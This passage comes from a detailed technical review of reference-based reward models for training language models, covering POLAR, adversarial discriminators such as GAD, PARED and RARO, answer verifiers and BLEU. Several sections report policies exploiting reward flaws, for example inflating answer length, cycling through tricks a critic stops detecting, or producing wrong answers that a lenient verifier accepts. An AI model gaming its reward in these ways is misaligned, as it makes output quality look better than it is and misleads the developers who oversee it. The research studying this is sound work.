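In the 7B version, the ordinary reward model accounts for 3.24 of the 6.69 points gained, or nearly half. References add 1.03 points and pre-training adds 2.42. In the 1.8B version, the ordinary model contributes much less, and pre-training accounts for about half of the total gain. Pre-training may matter most when the reward model is small, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

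The ordinary model's score of 59.73 is surprisingly high. It beats four of the five public reward models, the best of those four scoring 58.34, and comes within a point of WorldPM-72B. Its human rankings and the prompts used for reinforcement learning come mainly from the same two public datasets, so it was scoring familiar kinds of request. POLAR has the same advantage, so comparing it with the public reward models overstates how much its new method contributes, and the ablations are the fairer test.

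Pre-training helps most with chat and formatting. The three chat benchmarks above and FoFo, which tests whether a policy can follow detailed formatting rules, account for 82% of the 2.42-point average gain. The mean gain on the other 16 benchmarks is about half a point. This pattern fits a reward model that is especially sensitive to the form of its reference, as POLAR's strawberry scores also suggest.

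The table makes the contribution of references look more certain than it is. Adding them raised the WildBench score by 11.2 points with the 1.8B reward model but lowered it by 7.4 points with the 7B one. The researchers averaged over seeds but didn't publish the spread between runs. Since scores on single benchmarks changed that much, the 1.03-point difference in the average could be partly noise. The ablations also cover only one of the four policies.

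Some of POLAR-7B's advantage over the 7B ablation may come from training on more text rather than from learning to tell policies apart. The ablation starts from a language model trained on about 4 trillion tokens. POLAR-7B starts from a model of the same series and is then trained on another 3.6 trillion tokens, many of them written by larger models. The researchers could have separated the two effects by training another copy of the starting model on the same text with ordinary next-token prediction, and then giving it the same ranking round.

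### Learning from stronger models

POLAR's policies had another advantage over those trained with ordinary reward models, because their reward was based on 1.25 million reference outputs from four stronger models and they could learn from those models indirectly. Dou and colleagues also tried the simplest way to use such outputs, supervised fine-tuning, in which the policy learns to reproduce the references token by token. They used the same prompts and references.

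| Policy | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning with POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.49 | 56.44 | 63.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.95 | 54.66 | 60.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.49 | 65.82 | 70.47 |

Supervised fine-tuning barely changed the average for the two smaller policies, because large gains on some benchmarks offset large losses on others. InternLM3-8B gained 5.6 points on AlpacaEval and lost 9.3 on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Qwen2.5-7B's WildBench score dropped from 24.3 to 2.8. All three policies had already had extensive instruction training, and copying text from four other models probably damaged some of what they had learned. Reinforcement learning instead trains a policy on its own outputs, with a KL penalty that keeps it near its starting point.

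Supervised fine-tuning sometimes worked well. On AlpacaEval, it raised Qwen2.5-32B from 37.3 to 75.5, close to the 78.9 the model reached with POLAR. All three policies also scored higher with supervised fine-tuning than with POLAR on HellaSwag and on DROP, a reading comprehension test.

This experiment shows that training with POLAR improves a policy more than training it to copy the references. Every POLAR run used references from the same four sources, so the experiment doesn't test whether the strength of the models behind them matters. A policy might gain much less from references written by a model no better than itself. The experiment also omits fine-tuning on the references and then running reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, which is the obvious alternative for a developer who has both.

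### How much human labelling POLAR saves

The paper's claim that POLAR needs far fewer human labels is based partly on a figure of 40 million pairs for Skywork-Reward-8B. Elsewhere, the paper gives 80,000 pairs for the same model. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) also gives 80,000 for the model's second version. The 40 million figure probably comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a set of 40 million pairs, 26 million of them curated, for a later series of reward models.

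The mix-up also affects the performance comparison. POLAR's published tests include only the older Skywork models, not the later series, whose 8B model ranked first among open reward models on all seven benchmarks its developers used. The tests therefore don't show how POLAR compares with an ordinary reward model that did learn from tens of millions of pairs.

The ablations give a better measure of how much labelling POLAR saves. With the same 150,000 labelled prompts, InternLM3-8B averaged 3.45 points higher when trained with POLAR-7B than with an ordinary reward model, but this gain also required references for every training prompt and about 160,000 GPU-hours of pre-training.

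### When ranking accuracy fails to predict training

POLAR-1.8B and POLAR-7B score close together in the ranking test, at 74.0% and 76.3%. When they are used to train policies, the gap depends on the policy. Llama-3.1-8B finished 3.6 points higher with the larger reward model, and Qwen2.5-32B finished 1.9 points higher. For the other two policies, the difference was only about half a point.

The ablations give a clearer example. The 7B reward model without pre-training was more accurate than POLAR-1.8B (76.5% against 74.0%), but InternLM3-8B scored lower with it (60.76) than with POLAR-1.8B (62.60). Dou and colleagues conclude that ranking tests don't measure everything that makes a reward model useful. This is awkward for their choice of benchmark, RMB, because Zhou and colleagues had reported that RMB results correlate with success in training. Both findings can be true, since a correlation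 across many reward models can have clear exceptions.

One reason for the gap is that accuracy depends only on which of two outputs scores higher, while training also depends on how much higher. Suppose four bear stories run from best to worst. One reward model scores them 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0, ranking every pair correctly. Another scores them 3, 1, 2 and 0, ranking one of the six pairs incorrectly. With β at 0.5, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the best story against the worst by 1.06 using the first model's scores and by about 400 using the second's, so the less accurate model produces a far better policy.

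*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves a general version of this for policy-gradient training. If a reward model gives the initial policy's outputs nearly equal scores, the objective is almost flat, and both the reward and the true quality of the outputs rise slowly. This can happen no matter how accurate the reward model is. The spread of scores also depends on which policy's outputs are being scored, so the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another.

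That could explain why the larger POLAR model helped Llama so much more than it helped InternLM3 or Qwen2.5-7B. Comparing the spread of the two POLAR models' scores on each policy's outputs would test this. GRPO's rescaling would hide part of any such difference, but these runs used PPO.

Ranking tests also use a fixed set of outputs, usually for prompts unlike those in training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) measured how well accuracy predicts which reward model will improve a policy most. Accuracy on the training prompts predicted this much better than accuracy on RewardBench2, a popular public benchmark, which correlated negatively with improvement. RMB may therefore be a poor guide to how useful POLAR is on the prompts used to train these policies.

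Finally, training pushes a policy toward outputs that score well, which can expose scoring mistakes that a fixed test may miss. *R-Align* (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, each with a different language model as judge. The judges had similar accuracy on three benchmarks, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. But one policy kept improving on outside tests, while the other's performance collapsed.

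POLAR's training results therefore deserve more weight than its ranking results. They are also the stronger evidence that pre-training helps, since its benefit barely shows in the ranking test.

### What the scaling fit covers

Dou and colleagues also claim that POLAR improves predictably with size. They trained five reward models with between 50 million and 1 billion parameters, on up to 54 billion tokens, and measured the pre-training loss on held-out data. With N as the number of parameters and C as the amount of compute, used as efficiently as possible, the best fits were

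L = 0.9 · N^−0.0425

L = 2.4 · C^−0.0342

Both curves fit the measurements closely, with R² values of 0.989 and 0.991 (1 is a perfect fit). The loss falls slowly, by about 9% with ten times as many parameters and about 8% with ten times as much compute.

The loss can be converted into the typical probability that a model gives the correct sample, the one with the same author as the reference. A model that guesses has a loss of 0.69, or 50%. If N counts individual parameters, the formula gives a loss of 0.42 for the smallest model and 0.37 for the largest, or about 65% and 69%. Extending the curve to 7 billion parameters gives 0.34, or 71%.

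That is a long extension, because POLAR-7B is seven times the size of the largest model in the fit, and its pre-training used 67 times as many tokens as the longest of these runs. The curve also can't continue indefinitely, because it falls towards zero and the true loss has a floor above zero. Two policies sometimes write the same text, and neighbouring snapshots of one model must often be nearly indistinguishable, so some guesses will always be wrong.

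The fits also measure only how well a model recognises authorship, which doesn't directly show how useful it is as a reward model. The results for POLAR-1.8B before its ranking round show that recognising authorship is very different from predicting human preferences. Evidence that larger POLAR models train better policies comes from just two finished models. The larger one also had nearly four times as much pre-training text, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of size and data.

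### Results since the first paper

The paper passed peer review and appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2025. InternLM has since published another training run that starts from a stronger policy, Qwen3-8B with reasoning mode on, and uses a public dataset of outputs distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training with POLAR |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench (chat) | 58.43 | 72.09 |
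| AlpacaEval (chat) | 87.20 | 95.40 |
| MBPP (simple programs) | 83.66 | 93.00 |
| LiveCodeBench (harder programs) | 46.86 | 48.57 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 61.05 | 63.07 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 67.50 | 68.71 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 75.52 | 75.83 |

All 18 benchmarks in the full list improved, so POLAR can help a policy that already reasons at length. As in the earlier runs, the gains are largest in chat, with simple programming as the main exception. They are small on the hardest mathematics and science questions. The run has no comparison with another reward model or with supervised fine-tuning on the same data, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to POLAR.

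*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also used POLAR, to train agents that write peer reviews of scientific papers and replies to reviewers. POLAR supplied one part of the reward, which also covered the structure of the text and whether its citations were real, so POLAR's own contribution is hard to judge. The project also comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, and two of its researchers worked on POLAR.

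No outside group appears to have published a replication of the main results. The weights, the training code and the dataset for the Qwen3-8B run are public, so another group could repeat that run and add the missing comparisons.

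## Discriminators retrained as the policy learns

POLAR's weights stay fixed during reinforcement learning, so the score it gives an output doesn't depend on how often the policy already writes that output. An older approach trains a classifier, called a discriminator, to distinguish reference outputs from the policy's, uses its score as the reward, and keeps retraining it on new outputs as the policy changes. The discriminator is adversarial because the policy gets a higher reward when the discriminator misclassifies its outputs as reference outputs.

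### The classifier and its log ratio

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced the approach in 2016 as generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), for tasks where an expert can show what to do but a reward is hard to write down. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a loop in which the policy acts, a classifier learns to separate its actions from the expert's, and the classifier's output becomes the reward for the next policy update. Researchers usually test such methods on simulated robots and games. The same loop can train a language model if each complete output counts as one action.

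Suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of outputs from the target policy and the current policy π. The best possible estimate of the probability that a text came from the target is

D*(x, y) = π_target(y|x) / ( π_target(y|x) + π(y|x) )

and the log odds of that estimate are

log( D* / (1 − D*) ) = log( π_target(y|x) / π(y|x) )

This has the same form as the reward Dou and colleagues start from, except that the denominator has the current policy instead of the initial one. An output's reward therefore falls as the policy generates it more often.

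The table uses the earlier example of a target that answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time.

| Policy's current share of "yes" | Log ratio for "yes" | Log ratio for "no" | Lead of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.50 | −2.08 | 3.58 |
| 50% | 0.59 | −1.61 | 2.20 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | −0.10 | 2.30 | −2.40 |

The lead falls to zero as the policy reaches the target and reverses if the policy goes too far. The log ratio, averaged over the policy's own outputs, equals −KL(π ‖ π_target), which is highest when the two policies match. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, policies that start at 20%, 50% and 90% "yes" end at 87%, 88% and 90%. The frozen discriminator in the two-policy example pushed all three above 99.9%.

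Methods differ in how they turn the classifier's output into a reward. GAIL used −log(1 − D), a successor, AIRL, uses the log ratio itself, and other methods use log D. All three rise with the log ratio and give every output the same reward once the policy matches the target. But GAIL's version mainly rewards outputs that the policy writes too rarely, while log D mainly penalises outputs that it writes too often.

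These results assume a perfect classifier that is fully retrained after each policy update. They also imply that the useful part of the reward shrinks as the policy approaches the target. Near the target, a real classifier's scores are mostly noise, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would turn that noise into advantages as large as those from a useful signal.

### What each discriminator needs and what goes stale

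A frozen discriminator like POLAR's needs a large pool of policies and compute-intensive pre-training. After that, developers can apply it to a new target by supplying one reference per prompt. An adversarial discriminator can start from an ordinary language model, without a policy pool or human rankings. But it works for only one target, needs many outputs from that target to learn from, and has to keep training alongside the policy.

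A discriminator also becomes outdated quickly. It learns to detect patterns in the policy's outputs, but once the policy drops those patterns, the discriminator may not recognize the ones that replace them. POLAR avoids this problem because it doesn't model the current policy. Its pool of models still becomes outdated, since future policies and targets may produce text unlike that of any model in the pool.

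### A teacher known only by its text

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) applied the adversarial loop to distillation, which trains a smaller model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). They call the method generative adversarial distillation (GAD). Their teacher was GPT-5-Chat, which returns text but no token probabilities. They collected its answers to 200,000 prompts from a public chat dataset and trained open student models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

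The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with a scoring layer added. It reads a prompt and a single output, and training lowers the familiar Bradley–Terry loss with the teacher's output always in the preferred place:

−log σ( D(x, y_teacher) − D(x, y_student) )

The student's reward is D(x, y_student). This is formally an absolute score, since the discriminator doesn't take the teacher's answer as input when it scores the student's. The references affect the reward only through the discriminator's weights. Subtracting the teacher's score from the reward wouldn't change GRPO's advantages, because the subtracted term would cancel.

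Both networks need a warm-up of one pass through the data, in which the student learns to copy the teacher's answers by supervised fine-tuning and the discriminator trains on the same prompts. Skipping the student's warm-up lowered the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student's score on held-out chat prompts from 50.8 to 49.7, and skipping the discriminator's lowered it to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from supervised fine-tuning alone. A 3-billion-parameter student scored lower with a discriminator more than twice its size (47.8) than with one its own size (48.9). Ye and colleagues conclude that the two networks should be evenly matched.

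On this scale, GPT-4o rates each answer alongside one of its own, and 50 means parity. The results for the largest student are:

| Model | Score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B before training | 50.0 | 322 |
| After supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 50.6 | 319 |
| After GAD | 52.1 | 439 |
| GPT-5-Chat, the teacher | 51.7 | 329 |

The student scored slightly higher than its teacher, but only 1.7 points separated them before training, so the scale had little room to show a difference. More surprisingly, the student's answers were a third longer than GPT-5-Chat's, which would not happen if it had truly learned to write like its teacher. Language model judges often favour long answers. Ye and colleagues also chose each model's checkpoint by its GPT-4o score, provided its answers were of acceptable length. Human ratings give some independent support for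 GAD. In almost all comparisons with the original and supervised models, raters preferred GAD's answers more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time.

GAD's students scored higher than the supervised students but shared fewer short word sequences with the teacher. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that students memorise phrases under supervised training and learn broader style under GAD. In a toy experiment, the teacher's distribution had several peaks and the student could represent only one. Supervised training spread the student across all the peaks, while GAD concentrated it on a peak it could reach. Minimising KL(π ‖ π_target) tends to have the same effect when a student can't match the whole target, so retraining the discriminator doesn't guarantee that a student keeps its teacher's variety.

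### What happens when retraining stops

Ye and colleagues also tested a frozen discriminator. They trained it on the outputs of a student that had completed its warm-up, then held it fixed during reinforcement learning. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked nothing like the teacher's. This did not happen at any point in the full run with the retrained discriminator.

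When a neural discriminator goes wrong, it is hard to find out why. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) built one that people can interpret. Their method, PARED, reduces each answer to eight numbers: helpfulness and harmlessness ratings from another language model, the shares of five topics as measured by a topic model, and the answer's length. A logistic regression on these features, their squares and their pairwise products estimates the probability D that the answer is a demonstration rather than the policy's own, and the reward is log D.

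GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, not humans as the paper's title suggests. It answered 2,000 prompts twice, once for adults and once for children, and each audience has its own regression. A single policy, Qwen2.5-3B, learns to answer both audiences. Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the trained policy's answers against those of the original Qwen model. The table shows the share of comparisons the trained policy won, excluding ties.

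| Features | Starting point | Frozen discriminator | Retrained discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, including length | Original model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Eight, including length | After supervised fine-tuning | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Seven, without length | Original model | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Seven, without length | After supervised fine-tuning | 83.7% | 84.6% |

The collapse to 58.1% can be traced to answer length. The frozen regression had positive coefficients on both length and its square, so long answers could earn high scores whether or not they were good, though some interactions with other features had the opposite effect. During training, the policy's average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator's AUC, the chance that a random demonstration scores higher than a random policy output, had fallen to 0.076. The policy's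 answers therefore outscored the demonstrations about 92% of the time.

With retraining, those long answers entered the regression as examples of the policy's outputs, and length no longer raised the reward. Average length stayed near 648 tokens and the AUC near 0.54. Removing length from the features protected quality about as well, with or without retraining. Retraining therefore helped here mainly because the discriminator had one feature that the policy could easily exploit. A neural discriminator that reads raw text may have many such features, and developers can't simply delete them.

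### Keeping the policy's old outputs

Retraining only on the latest outputs creates a different weakness. The discriminator can lose the ability to detect a fault that the policy has stopped showing, and the policy can then return to that fault and earn a high reward. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a remedy for GAD. It keeps a pool of recent student outputs, each with its prompt and teacher answer, and draws half of every discriminator batch from the pool. The policy update still uses only fresh outputs.

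They prove that the best score under GAD's loss is

log( π_target(y|x) / q(y|x) ) + c(x)

where q is whatever mixture of outputs the discriminator trains against. With fresh outputs only, q is the current policy and the reward swings with each update. In their example, a teacher writes a good kind of answer 80% of the time and the student currently writes it 20% of the time, so the good kind leads by 2.77. If the student wrote it half the time in recent steps, including those outputs raises its share of q to 35% and cuts the lead to 2.01. The order is the same, but the reward reacts less to one batch.

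The pool also introduces a lag. In the yes-or-no example, if the policy has just reached the target's 90% while the pool still holds outputs that are 50% "yes", then q is 70% "yes", and "yes" scores 1.35 higher than "no", although the ideal difference is zero. Training pushes the policy past the target until the pool catches up. The pool has room for 4,096 comparisons, which cover only about 16 steps. This limits the lag, but it also means that examples of older faults drop out of the pool. The paper proves that pooling makes the reward more accurate if it reduces noise by more than the error it adds, but doesn't show that this condition holds in its runs.

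The pool helped modestly but consistently. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on GPT-5-Chat's answers, then had three judges score the trained models on four sets of chat prompts. The pool beat ordinary GAD in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set, with average gains between 1.0 and 2.0 points depending on the student and judge. Many of these comparisons share the same prompts and outputs, so they are far from independent.

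Their results also test GAD independently, and are less favorable to it than the original paper's. For the Qwen student, ordinary GAD beat supervised fine-tuning by an average of 0.5, 0.1 and 1.9 points under the three judges.

In the run with detailed measurements, GAD's discriminator picked the teacher's answer over the student's 89% of the time on average. Perfect imitation would have held it to 50%, at which point the reward should, in theory, vanish. These students never came close to that point. The pool made the discriminator's accuracy steadier and reduced the number of dips below 50% from six to one.

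### Judging one answer or two

Reference answers often leave out the reasoning behind them. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) address this case in *Escaping the Verifier* (ICML 2026) with a method called RARO. The policy writes its reasoning and then an answer, but the training data holds only questions and expert answers. Ordinary supervised training would have to raise the probability of the expert answer summed over every line of reasoning that could lead to it, and there are far too many to sum.

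Cai and colleagues instead look for a reward whose KL-penalised optimum makes the expert answers as probable as possible. Substituting the formula for that optimum into the log probability of the expert answers gives a simple rule for training the reward model:

(1/β) × ( average gradient of r on expert answers − average gradient of r on policy answers )

Training the reward model raises the reward for expert answers and lowers it for the policy's answers. The reward model, called a critic, is a language model that reasons in text before it labels an answer "expert" or "policy". If the reward is the probability of the label "expert", this training rule is ordinary reinforcement learning in which the critic receives 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO can therefore train both the critic and the policy.

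At first the critic judged each answer on its own. This works while the policy makes obvious mistakes, but it gets harder as the policy improves, because the critic has nothing to compare an answer with. If the policy matched the expert, the critic could only guess at each label. It could then give two equally good answers to the same question a 1 and a 0, and the policy would learn from that random difference. In the ablation with this critic, the policy's reward varied much more during training.

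RARO's final critic compares the expert's answer with the policy's and picks the one it judges to be the expert's. It can also call a tie, so it doesn't have to guess between two equally good answers. On mathematics problems the critic gets a reward of 0.55 for a tie, which is better than its expected reward for picking an answer unless its chance of being right is above 55%. The policy gets 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. Answers that the critic can't distinguish from the expert's therefore get the same reward every time instead of a random 0 or 1.

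One set of weights plays both roles, which saves memory. Half of the critic's training pairs come from a store of all the policy's past answers, a much longer memory than the pool that Ma and colleagues use. Each part contributed to accuracy when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems:

| Version of RARO | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 41.3% |
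| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| Critic reads one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic doesn't reason before deciding | 35.9% |
| No store of past answers | 35.4% |

Removing either the critic's reasoning or the stored answers eliminated nearly all of the advantage over supervised fine-tuning, which reached 35.7%. Without reasoning, the critic labeled everything a tie, which left the policy with no training signal. Without stored answers, the policy cycled through tricks that the critic no longer detected, until the critic also defaulted to ties. Each accuracy has a standard deviation of nearly two points, so the evidence for ties and for shared weights is weaker.

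The main results compare RARO with supervised fine-tuning on the expert answers and with reinforcement learning from a verifier. The Countdown task is to combine four numbers to make 24.

| Task and model size | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | RARO | With a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
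| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4% | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

RARO nearly matches training with a verifier on Countdown, where checking a sum is easy. On DeepMath, where the critic may have to solve the problem to know which answer is right, RARO achieves 55% to 60% of the gain from training with a verifier. Part of its lead over supervised fine-tuning comes from reasoning before answering. The supervised Countdown model learned to give answers directly, so extra tokens didn't help it, while RARO's accuracy rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens to 61.3% with 4,096.

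The DeepMath experiment also relies more on verification than the paper's title suggests, because its "expert answer" is only the known final answer, which a verifier would use too. The critic should call a tie when the policy's answer matches it. It called ties about 70% of the time, well above the policy's test accuracy of 41.3%, so many of those ties probably went to wrong answers. When a checkable answer exists, comparing answers directly is faster and more accurate. Each RARO training step took 15% longer than a verifier-based step on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath, and RARO also needed more steps on Countdown.

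Poetry is a better test of the intended use, and the closest to the bear story. Cai and colleagues took about 40,000 published poems and had GPT-5 write a prompt for each. GPT-5 then judged the trained policy's poems against the originals. The 7-billion-parameter policy won 25.0% of these comparisons when trained with RARO and 5.9% when trained with supervised fine-tuning. But the critic's and the policy's rewards rose and fell repeatedly during training. Scores on the validation prompts did too, although they improved overall. Because a poetry prompt has no single right answer, the critic could prefer very different poems at different steps.

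### Recognising the author or judging the answer

A discriminator can separate two sources of text well and still be a poor measure of quality. Wiliński and colleagues fitted PARED's regressions to separate GPT-5.1's demonstrations from the answers of a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B. On new prompts, the AUC was 0.833 for adult answers and 0.910 for children's. They then had the smaller model write 16 answers to each prompt and used the regression to choose one. The chosen answer beat a random one from the same set in only 58.2% of the comparisons that had a winner.

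The AUC measures how well the score separates one model's answers from another's, whereas selection requires ranking 16 answers from the same model. Wiliński and colleagues note that these 16 answers were often similar, which left little to gain from choosing among them. They also ran a control in which GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one with the instructions for its audience and one without, and the AUC fell to 0.676. Much of the original separation therefore probably came from differences between the models, and only part from the behaviour the demonstrations were meant to teach.

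*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) addresses this problem by changing how examples are labeled. In its method, R-AIRL, the positive examples include the expert's reasoning and any policy output that reaches the same final answer. The negative examples are policy outputs with a different answer and copies of the expert's reasoning with deliberate errors, such as a flipped sign or a changed number. Both sets contain policy text and expert-style text, so the discriminator can't tell the sets apart by style alone.

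They measured the effect with Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark:

| How the discriminator's examples are labelled | Accuracy after training | AUC for correct against incorrect outputs | Gain from choosing the best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By author | 31% | 0.62 | 4 points |
| By agreement with the expert's answer | 56% | 0.77 | 8 points |
| By agreement, with all the deliberate errors added | 56% | 0.85 | 18 points |

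Changing the labels nearly doubled accuracy. The deliberate errors did not improve the trained policy's accuracy, but they made the discriminator much better at choosing among the policy's outputs. Across the three versions, the reward's correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.54, while its correlation with formatting ended at 0.11, down from 0.28.

The labels rely on checking whether two final answers agree, as the program in ReFT does, although Fanconi and colleagues describe the labels as free of any verifier. Across three models and three datasets, R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine cases when the researchers picked the best version of the reward for each, but directly rewarding answer agreement alone beat R-AIRL in all nine. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, accuracy was 70.1% for supervised fine-tuning, 85.8% for R-AIRL and 89.0% for the answer check.

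R-AIRL adds a score for each token. The researchers planted one error in each of a set of correct solutions. In 55% to 81% of cases, depending on the model, the reward dropped most sharply within seven tokens of the error, compared with roughly a third expected by chance. Training on these per-token scores was risky, though. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 85.8% with one score per solution but only 38.4% with a score for every token. The labelling method also needs a final answer to compare, which a task like writing a story about a bear doesn't have.

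### Gains without closer imitation

Supervised fine-tuning already uses the references, so a developer needs to know what an adversarial discriminator adds. Wiliński and colleagues tested PARED from both starting points and compared it with Direct Preference Optimization, which used demonstrations as the preferred answers, and with reinforcement learning on the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, which used no discriminator. The table gives win rates against the original Qwen2.5-3B.

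| Training with 4,000 demonstrations | From the original model | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | 79.0% |
| Direct Preference Optimization | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Average of the two ratings | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

When training started from the original model, PARED did no better than the two ratings it takes as input, and worse than supervised fine-tuning. When training started from the supervised fine-tuned model, PARED added nearly seven points, while training on the ratings alone made the model worse. With only 500 demonstrations, PARED had a win rate of 64.6% starting from the original model and 65.5% starting from the fine-tuned one, compared with 57.9% for supervised fine-tuning alone.

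The pattern didn't hold for a second model, Gemma 3 4B. PARED raised its win rate from 50.1% after supervised fine-tuning to 61.8%, but the plain ratings raised it to 75.9%. VARL, a related method, adds a correctness check so that it doesn't rely on resemblance alone.

Better imitation also seems unlikely to explain PARED's gains after supervised fine-tuning. Wiliński and colleagues tracked the distance between the policy's features and those of the demonstrations on held-out prompts. When PARED started from the original Qwen model, this distance fell by 69%. When it started from the supervised model, the distance roughly tripled, from 0.0075 to 0.0236, mostly because the answers grew longer. The distance also grew in the other two runs that started from supervised models. The policy with the best win rate therefore moved away from the demonstrations on the features that define its reward.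 The regression may have helped there more by weighting helpfulness, harmlessness and length usefully than by measuring resemblance to the demonstrations, or the judge may have preferred the longer answers.

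## Other ways to score a response against a reference

Comparing a response with a reference requires deciding which differences matter. Discriminators learn this from examples, and they can end up scoring responses on length or authorship instead of quality. Developers can also decide it themselves, with a rule that compares only final answers or a formula that counts shared words. They can also use a model's token probabilities, or tell a language model judge in plain language what to look for.

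### Matching the final answer

A rule-based verifier extracts the final answer from an output and compares it with the known one:

r(x, y, y_ref) = 1 if the two answers are equivalent, and 0 otherwise

Comparing strings is enough for the babysitting problem, where the answer is 10. But the same formula can be written in many ways, so training code often passes formulas to a tool such as math-verify, which uses computer algebra to test whether two expressions are equal. Aggarwal and colleagues found that this kind of tool can miss correct answers. It failed to match −4ni with −4in, which differed only in the order of the letters and the typeface of the imaginary unit. It also rejected a correct infinite product because its index was m instead of n.

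A small verifier model can recognise such equivalent forms. In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models that read the question, the reference answer and the output, then label the output correct, incorrect or invalid. Invalid outputs break off, repeat themselves endlessly or refuse to answer. To find hard examples, they collected over 1.3 million outputs and discarded those on which three sizes of Qwen2.5 gave the same verdict. DeepSeek-V3 judged the rest under several prompts. Examples on which its verdicts agreed became training data, and people labelled the others. DeepSeek-V3 also rewrote reference formulas in up to three equivalent forms, to teach the verifier to accept them.

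Equivalence isn't always the right test. If a question asks for a simplified expression, an equivalent but unsimplified one is wrong. If the reference lists several acceptable answers, an output needs to match only one. A verifier therefore has to read the question as well as the two answers.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested verifiers on 168 pairs of answers that people had labelled as equivalent or not. They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three of the verifiers, once on competition problems with mostly numerical answers and once on problems whose answers are complex formulas. Before this training, the model averaged 13.3 on their benchmarks.

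| Verifier | Agreement with people | Score after training on competition problems | Score after training on complex formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 6.0% | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier (1.5B) | 82.7% | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 95.2% | 30.5 | 31.8 |

Math-verify's 6% score makes it look worse than it is, because the test contains only cases where it and OpenAI's o3 disagreed. One of them was right each time, so their scores add up to 100%. Math-verify's precision and recall imply that it rejected 70 correct answers in this sample and accepted 88 wrong ones.

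The choice of verifier hardly matters when answers are numbers, but it determines the result of training when they are complex formulas. Training with general-verifier made the policy worse. About one in six of the answers this verifier accepted in the test were wrong, and a policy can learn to produce wrong answers that a lenient verifier accepts.

Specialised training may also be unnecessary. CompassVerifier agreed with people 88.7% of the time at 7 billion parameters and 91.7% at 32 billion, while Qwen3-4B, a general model with a suitable prompt, reached 92.3%. Developers also can't edit the criteria stored in a verifier model's weights. *AutoVerifier* (2026) addresses this weakness and reports an average accuracy of 93.05% on four benchmarks.

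### Counting shared words

BLEU, a measure from machine translation, can score text that has no final answer to extract. With the usual equal weights, the formula is

BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

where pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference. BP is a penalty for short outputs. It equals 1 if the output is longer than the reference, and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the reference's length and c the output's.

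The formula weights every word equally. Suppose the reference is "There are three r's in the word strawberry". The wrong answer "There are two r's in the word strawberry" shares 7 of its 8 words, 5 of its 7 pairs, 3 of its 6 triples and 2 of its 5 four-word sequences, which gives a score of 0.59. The correct answer "The letter r appears three times in strawberry" shares no pair of words with the reference, so it scores zero, or slightly more if the software smooths the counts. POLAR-7B ranked a similar pair of answers correctly.

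Yet BLEU works surprisingly well on longer answers. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared it with people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. With five references from strong models, BLEU agreed with people 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer. A long answer contains many names, figures and headings that may match the reference, so one misleading word counts for less.

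The researchers then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO. The table shows average scores on four chat benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
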